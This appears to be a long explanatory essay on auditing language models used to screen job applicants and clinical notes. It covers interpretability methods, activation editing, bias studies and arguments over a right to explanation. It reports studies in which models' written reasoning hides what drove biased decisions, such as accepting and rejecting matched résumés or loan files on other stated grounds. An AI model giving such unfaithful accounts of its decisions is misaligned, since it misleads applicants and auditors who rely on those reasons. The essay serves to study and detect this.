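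Some of these disputes could become less important if developers keep dangerous material out of the training data, because auditors would have less to find. Barez and colleagues describe models with 6.9 billion parameters whose developers had filtered out text related to biological threats. The models still resisted relearning that knowledge after 10,000 steps of further training on such text. Filtering works less well for social bias, because documents about pathogens are easier to remove than every text in which people with certain names have worse jobs.

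Dan Hendrycks, who directs the Center for AI Safety, and the writer Laura Hiscott reject the ambitious programme more broadly. In *The Misguided Quest for Mechanistic AI Interpretability* (2025), they argue that a large model is a complex system, like the weather or a brain, whose behaviour depends on a huge number of weak interactions. An explanation short enough for a person to understand, they say, would leave out most of what makes the system work. They add that over about a decade the field has produced a series of promising methods, each of which disappointed on closer examination, and cite Google DeepMind's retreat from sparse autoencoders as a recent case. They would prefer researchers to work from the top down, identifying patterns across many activations that correspond to properties such as honesty, and then monitoring or changing those patterns.

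Some evidence supports them. Lindsey and colleagues themselves report that the mechanisms behind even simple answers seem to require overwhelmingly large graphs. The linear probe that beat the autoencoders in Google DeepMind's test is a top-down method, because researchers decide what to look for and then search the activations as a whole.

But top-down methods have failed too. Steering towards honesty, the sort of intervention that Hendrycks and Hiscott favour, had the lowest success rate in AuditBench. Barez and colleagues cite evidence that steering directions often work less well on related tasks than on the ones that produced them. A top-down search also requires researchers to name the property they are looking for first. Lindsey and colleagues argue that forming the right hypothesis will often be the hardest part, and report that several of their findings surprised them. Their judgement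 is reasonable, but they didn't test it by comparing their guesses with those of researchers who lacked the graphs.

The weather comparison also supports a weaker conclusion than the one Hendrycks and Hiscott draw. Meteorologists can't follow every movement of air, but they understand fronts and pressure well enough to explain many storms. Researchers might similarly find mechanisms that explain some of a language model's behaviour and help people control it. But the argument does undermine the hope that a complete and readable account of how a model works will arrive in time for anyone who must approve a hiring tool this year.

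### Models built to be readable

In *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions and Use Interpretable Models Instead* (2019), the computer scientist Cynthia Rudin argues for using transparent models rather than trying to explain opaque ones. If an explanation matched a model perfectly, she reasons, it would be equivalent to the model, and nobody would need the original. Any simpler explanation must therefore be wrong for some inputs, and the person affected can't tell whether it is wrong in her case. Rudin also denies that transparency usually reduces accuracy when the data consist of meaningful, well-organised items. She cites a few rules about age and past offences that predicted reoffending about as well as a widely used commercial system.

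A hospital could score résumés with a transparent rule, such as ten points for each year of ward work up to a maximum of 50, but something has to find the years of ward work in the text. The hospital could use a language model for that step alone. The model would fill in a form and quote the passage behind each entry, and the written rule would then compute the score. If the form credited the applicant with two years instead of six, she could see the error and the recruiter could correct it. The hospital would lose any information that the form has no place for, and the auditor would still have to test whether the model reads some applicants' résumés less accurately than others. But the auditor could check each entry against the résumé, which she cannot do with only a score of 62.

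For tasks that can't be reduced to a form, researchers have tried to make the language model itself more readable. In *Weight-Sparse Transformers Have Interpretable Circuits*, Gao and colleagues at OpenAI (2025) trained models on computer code while forcing almost all of the weights to be zero throughout. Each neuron could then read from and write to only a few places, which made training less likely to spread a concept across many neurons. For each of several simple tasks, the researchers then removed as much of the model as they could while keeping its performance above a fixed level.

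The part that remained was about 16 times smaller than in ordinary models that predicted text equally well, and was sometimes small enough to follow completely. In Python, for example, quoted text must end with the same kind of quotation mark that began it. In one sparse model, an early neuron detected quotation marks and another distinguished single from double ones. A later attention head used the first signal to find the opening mark and the second to copy its type to the end of the text.

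This is much closer to a readable mechanism than anything researchers have found in a large commercial model. However, Gao and colleagues estimate that sparse models need 100 to 1,000 times as much computation as ordinary models of similar ability, both to train and to run. With that requirement, nobody could currently build a competitive hiring tool this way. They also found it hard to keep the circuits readable beyond tens of millions of non-zero weights, which is tiny by the standards of current models. Barez and colleagues think it is unclear whether such designs can ever lead to complete understanding.

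The company Guide Labs accepts less detail in exchange for a lower cost. Its model Steerling-8B, released in February 2026, has 8 billion parameters and passes most of the information behind each prediction through a layer of concepts. The developers labelled about 33,000 of these in advance, and the model formed about 100,000 more during training. In simplified form, the vector from which the model predicts the next token is

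$$h = \sum_i a_i\, k_i + \sum_j b_j\, u_j + r$$

where $k_i$ are the directions of the labelled concepts, $u_j$ those of the concepts formed in training, $a_i$ and $b_j$ their strengths, and $r$ a remainder that no concept accounts for. The step from $h$ to the raw score of each token is linear, so each concept's contribution can be read off directly. If the concept "career break" took 2 points from the token for a high score, the auditor could see this, set the concept's strength to zero and run the model again.

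Guide Labs says that the concepts account for about 84% of the contribution to the model's predictions, and that the model has about 90% of the ability of comparable models despite using less training data. If independent tests confirm these figures, this design reduces performance far less than sparse weights do. However, an ordinary opaque network still determines how active each concept is. The auditor could learn that "career break" lowered a score without learning why the model applied that concept to this résumé. A concept may also carry information that its label doesn't cover, just as a probe for employment gaps may respond to age. Any influence through the remainder would have no label, so she would still need to change the names on the résumés and compare the scores.

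## Bias that outputs and stated reasons do not reveal

Changing the names on a set of résumés tests one kind of cue under one set of conditions. A model that passes may still treat applicants differently by race when the prompt describes a real employer, or when an applicant's college or writing style suggests their race. Its written reasoning may give no sign of this.

### From training text to a decision

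During training, a model improves its predictions with whatever patterns the text contains, fair or not. Suppose that in some collection of text, "arrested" is the next word in 3% of a certain kind of sentence when the person's name comes from group A, and in 1% when it comes from group B. If both groups appear equally often, a model that ignores names can do no better than predict 2% every time. The loss is the negative logarithm of the probability that the model gave to what actually came next, so its average is

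$$-0.02 \ln 0.02 - 0.98 \ln 0.98 \approx 0.0980$$

A model that distinguishes the groups predicts 3% and 1%, which lowers the average loss to about 0.0954. The gain is small, but training adjusts the weights to capture a huge number of similar gains.

Information about the group would also help a model predict neighbourhoods, colleges, illnesses and much else. A single direction in the activations can support all these predictions, and takes less space than a separate link from every name to every word. If texts about the group often mention prison and drug use, those mentions may come to activate the same direction. Later layers can use it in any task, including one that never appeared in training. When the hospital's model reads an applicant's name, the direction becomes active. If later weights connect that direction to the score, the score will shift.

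The model can still give a different reason, because it also writes its reasoning by predicting text. Recruiters rarely write that they rejected someone because of her name, so the model is more likely to cite her experience. This account is an inference from how training works. The hiring and clinical experiments support parts of it, but they test finished models and do not trace an association back to particular training documents.

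A model may also have learned a stereotype without using it in its output, as Salinas, McCormack and colleagues (2023) point out in *Im not Racist but*. They had GPT-3 complete phrases that began with a group's name and a word such as "love", "hate" or "can't", then used the completions as examples in further prompts until they had 100 statements about each group. To learn whether a model applies such stereotypes, researchers have to test its decisions.

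### Fair in simple tests, biased in realistic ones

In *Robustly Improving LLM Fairness in Realistic Settings via Interpretability*, Karvonen and Marks (2025) tested eight models on 111 real information technology résumés. They made copies of each résumé that differed only in names and pronouns, and asked the models whether to interview the candidate. Every prompt contained one of four warnings against discrimination, ranging from a short reminder of the law to three paragraphs on equal opportunity. They ran the test separately with each warning and averaged the results.

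Karvonen and Marks found that with simple prompts, the gap in interview rates between Black and White candidates was under two percentage points in all four open models. They then added details that a real employer might include, such as the company's name, the job's location and a description of the company's culture from Meta's careers page. The gap in Mistral Small 24B rose to 11 points. Three commercial models, GPT-4o, Claude 4 Sonnet and Gemini 2.5 Flash, developed gaps of 6 to 9 points when they answered only "yes" or "no". The largest average gap was 12 points, and some combinations of model, context and warning reached 15. Wherever a bias emerged, it favoured Black over White candidates and women over men.

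Small changes to the prompt had effects that were hard to predict. When the commercial models had to give a brief reason before answering, the gap in the Meta test disappeared. It returned when the researchers added that only the top 10% of candidates should get an interview. The researchers also deleted passages about diversity from Meta's page, since these might have explained the direction of the bias, but the gap stayed about the same size. Descriptions of General Motors and Palantir produced gaps in the same direction.

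Part of the difference between the simple and realistic prompts may come from the models' acceptance rates. The four open models accepted 86% to 95% of candidates in the simple setting and 40% to 83% in the realistic one. If a model accepts 95% of all candidates, the acceptance rates of two equally large groups can differ by at most 10 points, and few résumés are close enough to the borderline for a name to change the decision. This is another reason for the auditor to use the hospital's own instruction and its cut-off of 70.

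Removing names may not solve the problem. In another test, Karvonen and Marks added one line to anonymised résumés saying that the candidate belonged to a college's alumni technology network. They used two historically Black colleges, Howard and Morehouse, and two predominantly White ones of broadly similar standing in the same cities, Georgetown and Emory. The models favoured candidates from the historically Black colleges. College names also suggest prestige, region and academic focus, so this result alone doesn't prove that the models inferred race.

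### Two reasons for the same résumé

Keyword searches and a review by GPT-4o found no mention of race or gender in the reasons the commercial models gave for their biased decisions. Karvonen and Marks then looked more closely at Claude 4 Sonnet, which was trained to reason in writing and favoured Black and female candidates by 10 to 11 points in one setting. For 63 résumés, its decision changed when the candidate's name and pronouns changed. None of its reasoning for these decisions acknowledged either factor.

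In one pair, the model accepted "Tamika Williams" and rejected "Todd Baker", although both had the same degree and long experience in military computing. It described her skills as transferable to a private company, but cited his military background and lack of experience at a modern technology company as reasons to doubt that he belonged in the top tier. A recruiter who read either explanation alone would probably find it reasonable.

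If the model selected its words partly at random, some of the 63 decisions might have changed by chance, so the reasoning did not necessarily omit the real cause every time. But chance would not explain a consistent gap in one direction. *Biases in the Blind Spot* (Arcuschin, Chanin and colleagues, 2026) reports a similar result for Claude Sonnet 4 judging loan applications. Adding a sentence that associated the applicant with a minority religion instead of a majority one raised approvals by 3.7 points. When the decision changed, the reasoning cited religion in only 12.4% of responses. In one example, it presented the same debt-to-income ratio as a serious problem in the rejected application and as an acceptable risk in the approved one.

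A model's activations may contain warning signs of bias that its stated reasoning does not. Karvonen and Marks used sparse autoencoders to examine models that seemed fair on simple prompts. Models whose answers were more influenced by latents related to race or gender later appeared to show larger gaps between groups on realistic prompts. But the researchers tested only a few models and could have run the analysis in many ways, and their attempts to predict which warning signs would fail gave inconsistent results.

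### Moving every candidate to the midpoint

A warning in the prompt leaves information about race in the activations. Karvonen and Marks tried changing the activations instead, with a method called affine concept editing. To edit race, they took four steps at each layer:

1. They ran the model on short artificial scenarios about Black and White people and averaged the activations for each group.
2. They subtracted one average from the other, divided each entry by its standard deviation and scaled the result to length 1. This gave a direction $u$.
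3. They measured how far each group's average lay along $u$ and took the midpoint, $b$.
4. As the model processed a résumé, they moved every activation vector to $b$ along that direction.

If $r_+$ and $r_-$ are the two averages and $v$ is an activation vector, the midpoint and the edit are

$$b = \tfrac{1}{2}\,(r_+ \cdot u + r_- \cdot u), \qquad v' = v - (v \cdot u - b)\,u$$

Suppose the group averages along $u$ are 4 and 2, so $b$ is 3. If $u = (1, 0)$ and a candidate's activations are $v = (3.8, 1)$, the edit subtracts 0.8 from the first number and gives (3, 1). A candidate with activations (2.4, 1) also ends up at (3, 1). The model can no longer use this direction to distinguish the two candidates, but the edit preserves any information in the second number.

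Ordinary ablation moves both candidates to 0, which is far from either group's normal position. In early trials this worked for Gemma 2 and Mistral, but the Gemma 3 models could no longer give valid answers. Moving candidates to the midpoint worked for all four open models. With a similar edit for gender, the remaining gaps were typically under 1 point and always below 2.5, even in the realistic settings where warnings had failed.

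The edit also greatly reduced the gap between colleges, even though the researchers had derived the direction from scenarios that contained no college names. This is their best evidence that the models had inferred race from the college, but it is not conclusive, because a direction that separates Black from White people in artificial text could also carry information about class or prestige.

The table shows the loss in general ability, measured by a multiple-choice test called MMLU, and the percentage of candidates each model accepted in the realistic setting.

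| Model | MMLU before | MMLU after | Accepted before | Accepted after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral Small 24B | 79.9 | 79.8 | 39.7 | 32.9 |
| Gemma 2 27B | 75.7 | 75.2 | 79.6 | 79.3 |
| Gemma 3 27B | 77.3 | 76.2 | 83.1 | 86.7 |
| Gemma 3 12B | 73.2 | 69.5 | 53.5 | 67.0 |

The loss of ability is small except in Gemma 3 12B. The changes in acceptance deserve more attention than they get in the paper, which attributes them mainly to the correction of bias. Even if Gemma 3 12B had a gap of 15 points, the largest for any combination in the study, raising the lower group to the level of the higher one would increase average acceptance by only 7.5 points. It rose by 13.5, so the edit must have made the model more lenient overall. A hospital that used such an edit would have to set its cut-off again and check that the model still ranked candidates sensibly.

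Editing a model's activations requires access to them, so Karvonen and Marks could apply the method only to open models. A firm that rents a commercial model through an interface could not use it on its screening tool, and the hospital might not be able to either. Karvonen and Marks also tested only two racial groups and two genders, and mostly left out detailed job descriptions.

### A latent for race in clinical notes

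Ahsan and Wallace (2025), in *Can SAEs Reveal and Mitigate Racial Biases of LLMs in Healthcare?*, began with a model's internal features and then looked for their effects. They ran discharge summaries, the notes a hospital writes when a patient leaves, through the 2-billion- and 9-billion-parameter versions of Gemma 2. A sparse autoencoder at a middle layer of each model produced about 16,000 latents. They recorded each latent's highest activation in each note, then trained a classifier to predict from these values whether the patient was Black or white.

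In both models, the most useful latent for this prediction was one that responded to references to African Americans. Only 4.3% of the notes mentioned race, so the latent must also have responded to other content. Used alone, it predicted an individual patient's race modestly well, with an AUROC of 0.63 in the smaller model and 0.72 in the larger one, where guessing gives 0.5.

Some of the passages that activated the latent most strongly contained the words "Black" or "African American", and others described conditions that are relatively common among Black patients, such as high blood pressure in pregnancy. But the latent also activated on mentions of cocaine use, incarceration, gunshot wounds and altercations with the police. Ahsan and Wallace found similar associations in gpt-oss-20b, an open model from OpenAI.

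To test whether the latent affected answers, they gave the models 500 short accounts of hospital stays. The prompt asked for the patient's race, whether the patient was at risk of becoming belligerent, and the reasons. Increasing the latent's activity raised the share of "yes" answers by 51 percentage points in the smaller model and 80 in the larger one. Doing the same with latents for white patients lowered the share by 1 point in the smaller model and raised it by 9 in the larger one.

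The prompt required the models to state the patient's race, and when steered towards the Black latent, they usually stated that the patient was African American. But no reasoning chain from either model contained a race-related term. In one example, before steering, the smaller model answered that the note did not mention race and that the patient was not at risk. After steering, it answered that the patient was African American and at risk, and cited the patient's stress, anxiety and psychiatric medication.

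These large effects do not measure how much more often an unmodified model would call a Black patient belligerent. Ahsan and Wallace chose the steering strength on 100 other accounts, using a score that rose with the share of "yes" answers and fell as the text became less natural, which favoured strengths with a large effect. The latent also responds to violence and prison, so steering may have added those ideas along with race. The experiment still shows that this mixture of associations can change a model's answers without race appearing in its stated reasons.

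Removing the latent worked well in a simple task. The researchers asked the model to invent 500 case histories of patients with each condition and counted how many of the patients were Black. They compared removing the latent with instructing the model to avoid demographics that merely reflected stereotypes.

| Condition | Model | No change | Instruction | Ablation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cocaine abuse | 2B | 88% | 64% | 46% |
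| Gestational hypertension | 2B | 85% | 71% | 52% |
| Uterine fibroids | 9B | 99% | 84% | 73% |

The results were much weaker when the models had to assess patients from clinical notes or decide whether to give pain medication. Ahsan and Wallace described the patient as either African American or white in otherwise identical cases and found a statistically significant difference in all five combinations of task and model, but the differences were modest. Describing the patient as African American rather than white would have raised a 50% chance of a "yes" to about 54% for cocaine abuse and about 62% for fibroids. The larger model was less likely to give pain medication to Black patients than to white patients, while the smaller model was more likely to.

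Ablating all seven or nine latents related to race had no effect on the gap in three of these five cases and reduced it only slightly in the other two. Ablating them in five layers at once worked no better. An instruction not to make assumptions based on race reduced the gap in four cases but overcorrected in the fifth, on cocaine abuse.

Ahsan and Wallace suggest that in complex clinical tasks, race is more widely spread through the activations and entangled with medical concepts. Alternatively, the latents may have captured too little of what the model represents about race. Detectors built from a few latents similarly did worse than a linear probe at spotting harmful requests. The successful hiring edit used directions computed from the full activations and changed every layer. Running that edit on the clinical notes would help distinguish between the two explanations.

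### Why the bias runs in opposite directions

Black candidates had a better chance of an interview in the hiring experiments, while activating a latent for Black identity made patients seem more dangerous in the clinical ones. Differences between model families cannot fully explain this, because both sets of experiments included Gemma 2 models, though of different sizes. The tasks and cues also differed. A name on a résumé may not activate the same associations as a latent that responds to prison and gunshot wounds.

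Newer studies of hiring mostly agree with Karvonen and Marks on the direction. Gao, Jiang and Yan (2026), in *Can LLMs Hire Fairly?*, gave 14 models 24,024 pairs of invented candidates for real US job postings. Each pair differed only in names that Americans associate with Black or White people. Only pairs that receive different answers provide evidence of a gap. If $b$ is the number of pairs in which only the White-named candidate gets a "yes", and $c$ the number in which only the Black-named one does, the test statistic is

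$$\chi^2 = \frac{(|b - c| - 1)^2}{b + c}$$

GPT-3.5-turbo, released in 2023, gave $b = 953$ and $c = 443$. The statistic is about 186. If names had no effect, it would exceed 3.84 only 5% of the time. The difference of 510 pairs equals a gap of 2.12 points in favour of White names, slightly more than the 1.6 points that an earlier field experiment found among large American employers. The 13 models from 2024 or later showed either no significant gap or one favouring Black names by up to 3.01 points. On gender, GPT-3.5-turbo favoured men by 1.92 points, while most later models favoured women.

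Gao and colleagues suggest that post-training, which follows a model's initial training to predict text, first reversed the original bias and then moved models towards neutrality. The results for OpenAI's models fit this explanation, since GPT-4o-mini favoured Black names by 0.61 points and the later GPT-5.4-mini showed no significant gap on race or gender. But the sample contains only one model from 2023, and the researchers did not test models before and after post-training, so the explanation remains a hypothesis.

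Arcuschin and colleagues tested seven models on hiring, loans and university admissions, and found biases that the models did not mention in their reasoning. All 22 of these gender biases favoured women, and all 21 of the racial or ethnic ones favoured minorities. The hiring effects were 3 to 5 points, smaller than the 6 to 12 that Karvonen and Marks measured on the same résumés. One likely reason is that the models wrote out their reasoning, which had also reduced the gap in some of the earlier tests.

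The direction of bias can also change with the question, even for the same candidates. Gerszberg, Hamori and Lo (2026), in *Quantifying Gender Bias in Large Language Models*, asked older models such as Llama 2 and GPT-3.5 to rate candidates, decide whether to hire them and propose a salary. The models were generally more likely to hire women and rated them as better qualified, yet most offered them less money. Across all industries the pay gap was under 3 cents in the dollar, but in consulting one model offered women 89 cents for every dollar it offered men. An auditor who tested only the hiring decision would have concluded that these models favoured women.

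*Gender Bias in LLM Hiring Decisions* (2026), a study set in Japan, suggests that gendered language in a job description could also affect which gender a model favors. It describes widespread preferences for women in earlier tests but also a contrary finding. Arcuschin and colleagues tested hiring only for a software engineering post. Neither their results nor those from information technology résumés show which gender a model would favor when screening nurses, a profession with the opposite gender stereotype.

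### Dialect as a hidden cue

Training models to avoid recognisable discrimination may work for some signals of race in a prompt but not others. In *Dialect prejudice predicts AI decisions about people's character, employability, and criminality*, Hofmann and colleagues (2024) gave models texts in African American English and in Standard American English without mentioning the writer's race. African American English is a dialect with its own consistent grammar, in which "she be working nights" means that she usually works nights. In one version of the test, the two texts had the same meaning, so any difference in the model's judgement had to come from the dialect.

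The models assigned less prestigious jobs to speakers of African American English. In a hypothetical murder trial, they also chose the death penalty more often when the defendant's statement was in that dialect. Larger models were no less prejudiced. Training with human feedback widened the difference between overt and covert stereotypes. After this training, the models described African Americans more favourably when the prompt named the group, but still associated the dialect with negative traits. The study tested models including GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, which are now old.

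Newer models show the same weakness. *Large Language Models Reproduce Racial Stereotypes When Used for Text Annotation* (2026) reports that all 19 models tested, from nine organisations, rated texts in African American English as less professional in tone and their writers as less educated. All 19 also rated the writers as less hireable, and the difference was statistically significant in 14. Sixteen rated the writers as less intelligent. Employers' conventions about what sounds professional might partly explain the low ratings for tone, but they would not justify the low ratings for intelligence. The pattern was much less uniform for names than for dialect.

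The training data may contribute to bias against African American English. *Dialect vs Demographics* (2026) cites estimates that texts in the dialect make up 0.007% to 0.18% of the documents in major datasets, partly because filters remove them disproportionately. It also cites evidence that reward models, which score answers during later training, often prefer mainstream English. Such training could reduce open prejudice while reinforcing a preference against the dialect.

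The problem extends beyond American dialects. Abdullah and Orji (2026), in *From a River in Gilead to the Inference Distributions*, tested judgements about housing using two American and two Nigerian varieties of English, and found that bias varied with both racial identity and the prestige of the variety. *Side-by-side Comparison Amplifies Dialect Bias in Language Models* (2026) found a stronger bias when a model judged texts together. A tool that ranks applicants against one another might therefore penalise dialect more than one that scores each separately, though the researchers did not test the effect in a complete hiring process.

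Most résumés contain little dialect, but cover letters and transcripts of recorded interviews may contain more. The auditor could compare the scores of the original answers with the scores of versions rewritten by a speaker of the dialect. She would need to check that both versions contained the same information, which is harder than changing a name.

### Biases that nobody has named

All these tests began with an attribute that somebody had thought of. Arcuschin and colleagues tried to automate the choice of attributes without using the tested model's weights. Their program showed another language model 30 applications from each task and asked which details might affect decisions. For each suggested detail, it wrote versions of the applications with more or less of that detail and compared the tested model's decisions. It tightened the threshold for statistical significance as the number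 of suggestions grew, and discarded any detail that appeared in the tested model's reasoning as a factor in more than 30% of the cases where the decision changed.

The program found the familiar biases on race and gender, along with some that earlier studies had not tested. In the software engineering task, QwQ-32B's acceptance rate was 4 points higher when candidates' résumés showed greater ability in Spanish, although the job description did not ask for any language. In the loan task, two Gemma models favoured applicants who wrote in a formal tone, by 3.3 and 4.4 points. Three models favoured applicants with better English. Arcuschin and colleagues use "bias" only to mean a consistent effect, since an employer or lender might have a legitimate reason to consider some of these factors.

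The program can also make a biased model appear unbiased if the model writes openly about race. Grok 4.1 Fast mentioned one race-related factor in 67.5% of its initial responses, compared with 6% for GPT-4.1, so the program discarded many of Grok's racial effects. In loan decisions, Grok often mentioned an applicant's background but called it irrelevant, and an auditor would still have to check that claim.

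Another language model has to suggest each factor, so the search will miss any factor that model does not suggest. Peng, Movva and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, propose using sparse autoencoders to find candidates instead. They accept that other methods are often better at detecting or changing a concept that a researcher has already named. But they argue that a dictionary of latents supplies thousands of concepts without anyone having to choose them, and researchers can then select those that predict an outcome.

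Peng and colleagues describe one application in which researchers trained a sparse autoencoder on vectors representing news headlines, selected latents that predicted how many readers a headline attracted, and had a language model label them. This produced more statistically significant hypotheses than several alternatives, including asking a language model directly. A similar analysis of people's ratings of models' answers found unexpected preferences, including one for toxic responses. Peng and colleagues also suggest using the method on hiring tools but do not test one.

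The hospital's auditor could apply the same procedure to several thousand past applications. She would look for latents that predicted the score among applicants with similar qualifications, label the strongest latents, and vary each labelled factor in pairs of résumés. Testing 16,000 latents at the usual 5% threshold would produce about 800 false alarms, so she would need a much stricter threshold and a fresh set of résumés to confirm her findings. She might not need the hiring model's activations, because she could train the autoencoder on vectors from a different model, as in the headline study.

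Peng and colleagues point out that an unreliable latent does less damage here than in a detector. When a latent points to a concept, such as membership of a particular sports club, the auditor can test that concept directly and discard it if the scores do not change. But this check cannot find a concept that has no latent, and rare concepts are the most likely to lack one.

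## What is owed to people judged by an opaque model

Tests for bias compare groups of applicants. But even if the tool treats every group alike, the nurse who scored 62 has a complaint of her own, because she lost the chance of an interview and doesn't know why. Philosophers disagree about whether the hospital owes her an explanation, and what kind. The hospital can describe its procedure, but nobody can yet reliably tell her what happened inside the model.

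### Acting on the rules and contesting them

In *The Right to Explanation* (2022), the philosopher Kate Vredenburgh argues that people need explanations to look after their interests in institutions that have power over them. She calls this "informed self-advocacy" and divides it into three abilities:

- representation, which means making one's interests and values known to decision-makers, for example by commenting on a proposed rule;
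- agency, which means planning to meet the rules, for example by gaining a qualification;
- accountability, which means getting mistakes and unfair decisions corrected.

Following the philosopher T. M. Scanlon, she treats a right as a limit on what decision-makers may do. To count as a right, the limit must protect an important and widespread interest from a real threat, protect it better than the alternatives would, and impose only burdens that nobody could reasonably reject. She thinks the interest is strong enough to justify a right in hierarchical institutions that people can't realistically avoid. These include private firms as well as courts and welfare offices, because firms distribute goods that people need.

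One of her examples is a model that Washington, D.C., introduced in 2009 to evaluate teachers. The city used its results when deciding whom to dismiss, and teachers could not find anyone to explain why they had lost their jobs. They could not challenge the decision or learn how to do better.

Someone contesting a decision may need an explanation of it as well as evidence that it was unfair. Vredenburgh considers the case of Kyle Behm, who had bipolar disorder and applied for several low-skilled service jobs in 2012 and 2013. He was qualified, but every employer rejected him, and all of them used personality tests. A friend told him that his result was "red", the lowest category. His father, a retired lawyer, filed a discrimination complaint. Most applicants don't have a lawyer in the family and would not know what to make of such a result. To contest it, they would need to know why the employer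 considered the test relevant to the job.

The nurse would therefore need what Vredenburgh calls a normative explanation, which states a rule and the main reasons for it. For example, the hospital might say that it gives less credit for ward work done more than five years ago because clinical skills fade. To plan her next step, she would also need a causal explanation of what generally leads to success under the rules.

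This second explanation, as Vredenburgh intends it, identifies what causes the result the institution cares about, such as good work on a ward. If the nurse learned that supervised practice makes people better nurses, she would have a reason to seek it. A list of changes that would have raised her score is different, because if it showed that the word "leadership" added three points, she could simply insert the word.

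### What the refused applicant could demand

Vredenburgh's argument supports a weaker claim for the nurse than she might hope. Vredenburgh allows explanations to be more abstract when an institution distributes benefits than when it distributes harms or entitlements. She treats credit as an entitlement and regards one refusal of credit as more serious than one employer's refusal of a job. She also leaves open how many labour-market decisions require an explanation.

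On this view, the nurse could ask for the general rules and the reasons behind them, but not necessarily for the cause of her score of 62. The hospital would owe a fuller justification once a suspicious pattern appeared. As an example of a warning sign, Vredenburgh cites a breach of a rule of thumb that US regulators described in 1979, under which each group's selection rate should be at least about 80% of the highest group's rate. If the hospital interviewed 20% of one group and 15% of another, the ratio would be 75%, and it would have to defend its screening method.

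No single applicant can see such a pattern. Vredenburgh therefore thinks people should have free access to experts and advocates, who could collect and compare complaints. She points to Indiana, where an automated welfare system sent people notices of "failure to cooperate". Claimants could once ask a caseworker which document or signature was missing, but after the change they had nobody to call.

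People who know the general rule a system follows can sometimes find mistakes in their own cases. An Australian program looked for welfare overpayments by spreading each person's annual income evenly over the year. Someone who earned everything in six months and claimed benefits in the other six appeared to have had income while claiming. Once campaigners publicised the method, people could see the error and contest their debts without an explanation of how the program had calculated each one.

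The hospital's tool may have no comparable rule to publish. Vredenburgh argues that explaining algorithms is practical because computer scientists can build a simpler model with explicit rules and check whether its outputs match. This is more plausible for a credit score with a few dozen inputs than for a language model that reads free text. An analyst could fit a simple rule to several thousand résumé scores, but some applicants would then receive a misleading account without knowing it, which is Rudin's objection to simplified explanations. Vredenburgh accepts that simplified models can create an illusion of understanding. She would rule out opaque methods in some high-stakes decisions and tolerate rougher explanations in others. Rudin's alternative, a score computed from written rules, would avoid the problem.

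*No right to an explanation*, an article forthcoming in *Philosophy and Phenomenological Research*, argues that in most cases people have no right to most kinds of explanation, including explanations of specific bureaucratic decisions.

A related objection is that a useful explanation must be true and checkable, but nobody can write down in advance everything that makes a good nurse. A hospital that used only criteria it could state and check might therefore choose worse nurses. Even an experienced interviewer may be unable to say fully why one candidate impressed her. This is a good reason not to demand a complete account of the judgement, but a much weaker reason to refuse the nurse a check on the facts. If the tool misread her record, the hospital could correct the error without settling what makes a good nurse.

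### Treatments that work for unknown reasons

The nurse may need an explanation of how the tool works less than proof that it does. The philosopher Alex John London made a similar argument about medicine in 2019. Doctors prescribed aspirin for decades before anyone understood how it worked, and they prescribe lithium for bipolar disorder although its mechanism is still uncertain. Doctors have also adopted treatments because of convincing theories, and trials later showed that the treatments were useless or harmful. London concluded that doctors should give more weight to a diagnostic system's tested accuracy than to explanations of its results, and should use the system only for purposes for which it has been validated.

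A drug trial remains informative because the next tablet contains the same compound. A language model can change with each release, so a hospital that relied on London's argument would have to keep testing. If the old version made mistakes in 10% of cases and the new one in 12%, the number of cases needed for an 80% chance of detecting the difference would be about

$$n \approx \frac{(1.96 + 0.84)^2\,(0.10 \times 0.90 + 0.12 \times 0.88)}{(0.12 - 0.10)^2} \approx 3{,}800$$

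for each version. Running both versions on the same cases would usually reduce this number, and several hospitals could share the work if they used the same instruction. They would also need the provider to keep the old version available until they had finished testing the new one.

In hiring, the test cases often have no known right answer. Researchers in a clinical trial can record whether patients recover, but a hospital sees only how the nurses it hires perform, so it never learns how the applicant who scored 62 would have done. To estimate the tool's errors among low-scoring applicants, the hospital would have to interview and hire some of them at random.

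London was also discussing decisions meant to benefit the patient. A patient can reasonably accept an unexplained diagnosis if the system is accurate for people like her and she will get the treatment she needs. Software that screens applicants serves the hospital, and an applicant can't learn from its average accuracy whether it misread her record. His argument therefore supports repeated testing in both settings, but testing can replace a personal explanation more easily in the clinic.

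### Human judges and shared errors

A human recruiter might also have rejected the nurse without giving a true reason. John Zerilli and colleagues argued in 2019 that demands for transparency often hold algorithms to a higher standard than people. People accept a judge's stated reasons without asking for a record of her brain activity, although she may not know everything that influenced her. Zerilli and colleagues thought algorithms should have to provide reasons of a similar kind, not a full description of their inner workings.

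A hiring model should be compared with real recruiters rather than ideal ones, but that standard does not require anyone to take the model's stated reasons at face value. Researchers send employers matched résumés partly because recruiters' own accounts are poor evidence about discrimination. They can test a model much more thoroughly, since it can score the same résumé 400 times under different names without earlier copies affecting the result. Because this testing is easier, it is fair to demand more of it for a model than for a recruiter.

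Recruiters at different hospitals can also make different mistakes. Imagine ten hospitals whose recruiters each have a 30% chance of wrongly rejecting the nurse, independently of one another. The probability that all ten reject her is $0.3^{10}$, or about six in a million. If all ten instead use the same model with the same instruction, and it has a 30% chance of wrongly rejecting her and gives her the same score each time, that probability rises to 30%, although the average number of wrongful rejections is still three.

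Real cases fall in between. Recruiters often share prejudices, and hospitals that use the same model may write different instructions. Still, the calculation shows why a comparison with one fallible recruiter is incomplete. Behm's experience is a warning, since he faced a personality test at every employer. Vredenburgh similarly argues that if the law required banks to use several scoring models, people would have less need for a personal explanation of any one of them.

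One advantage of shared errors is that a single correction can help every applicant. But each hospital sees only its own rejection, so someone has to collect results from many employers to discover that the same model produced them.

### When the explanation is wrong

The hospital could ask the model to explain the 62 and forward its answer to the nurse, which might be "limited recent ward experience". Herrera separates truthfulness, which is agreement with the facts, from faithfulness to the model's own process. If the nurse has little recent ward experience, the answer is truthful, but it is unfaithful if the score fell because of a gap in her employment. She could check the answer against her résumé, find it correct and still be misled about why she was rejected.

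Vredenburgh argues that people who act on a false explanation change their behaviour without improving their chances, or fail to hold the right person to account. For example, the nurse might spend a year on a ward because of a false explanation and score 62 again.

In *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (2025), a case that reached the Court of Justice of the European Union (CJEU), a mobile phone company had refused a customer in Vienna a €10-a-month contract after Dun & Bradstreet, a credit assessment firm, rated her automatically. The firm told her that it had given certain data about her "equal weighting", and the score it disclosed suggested very good credit. According to the Austrian court, there were clear signs that this information was wrong, because the actual assessment had treated her as unable to afford the contract.

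An unreliable explanation can be a better guide to action than none. If four features of the nurse's résumé are equally likely to have lowered her score, a guess will be right 25% of the time. An explanation that is right 40% of the time improves her odds, provided she knows how far to trust it.

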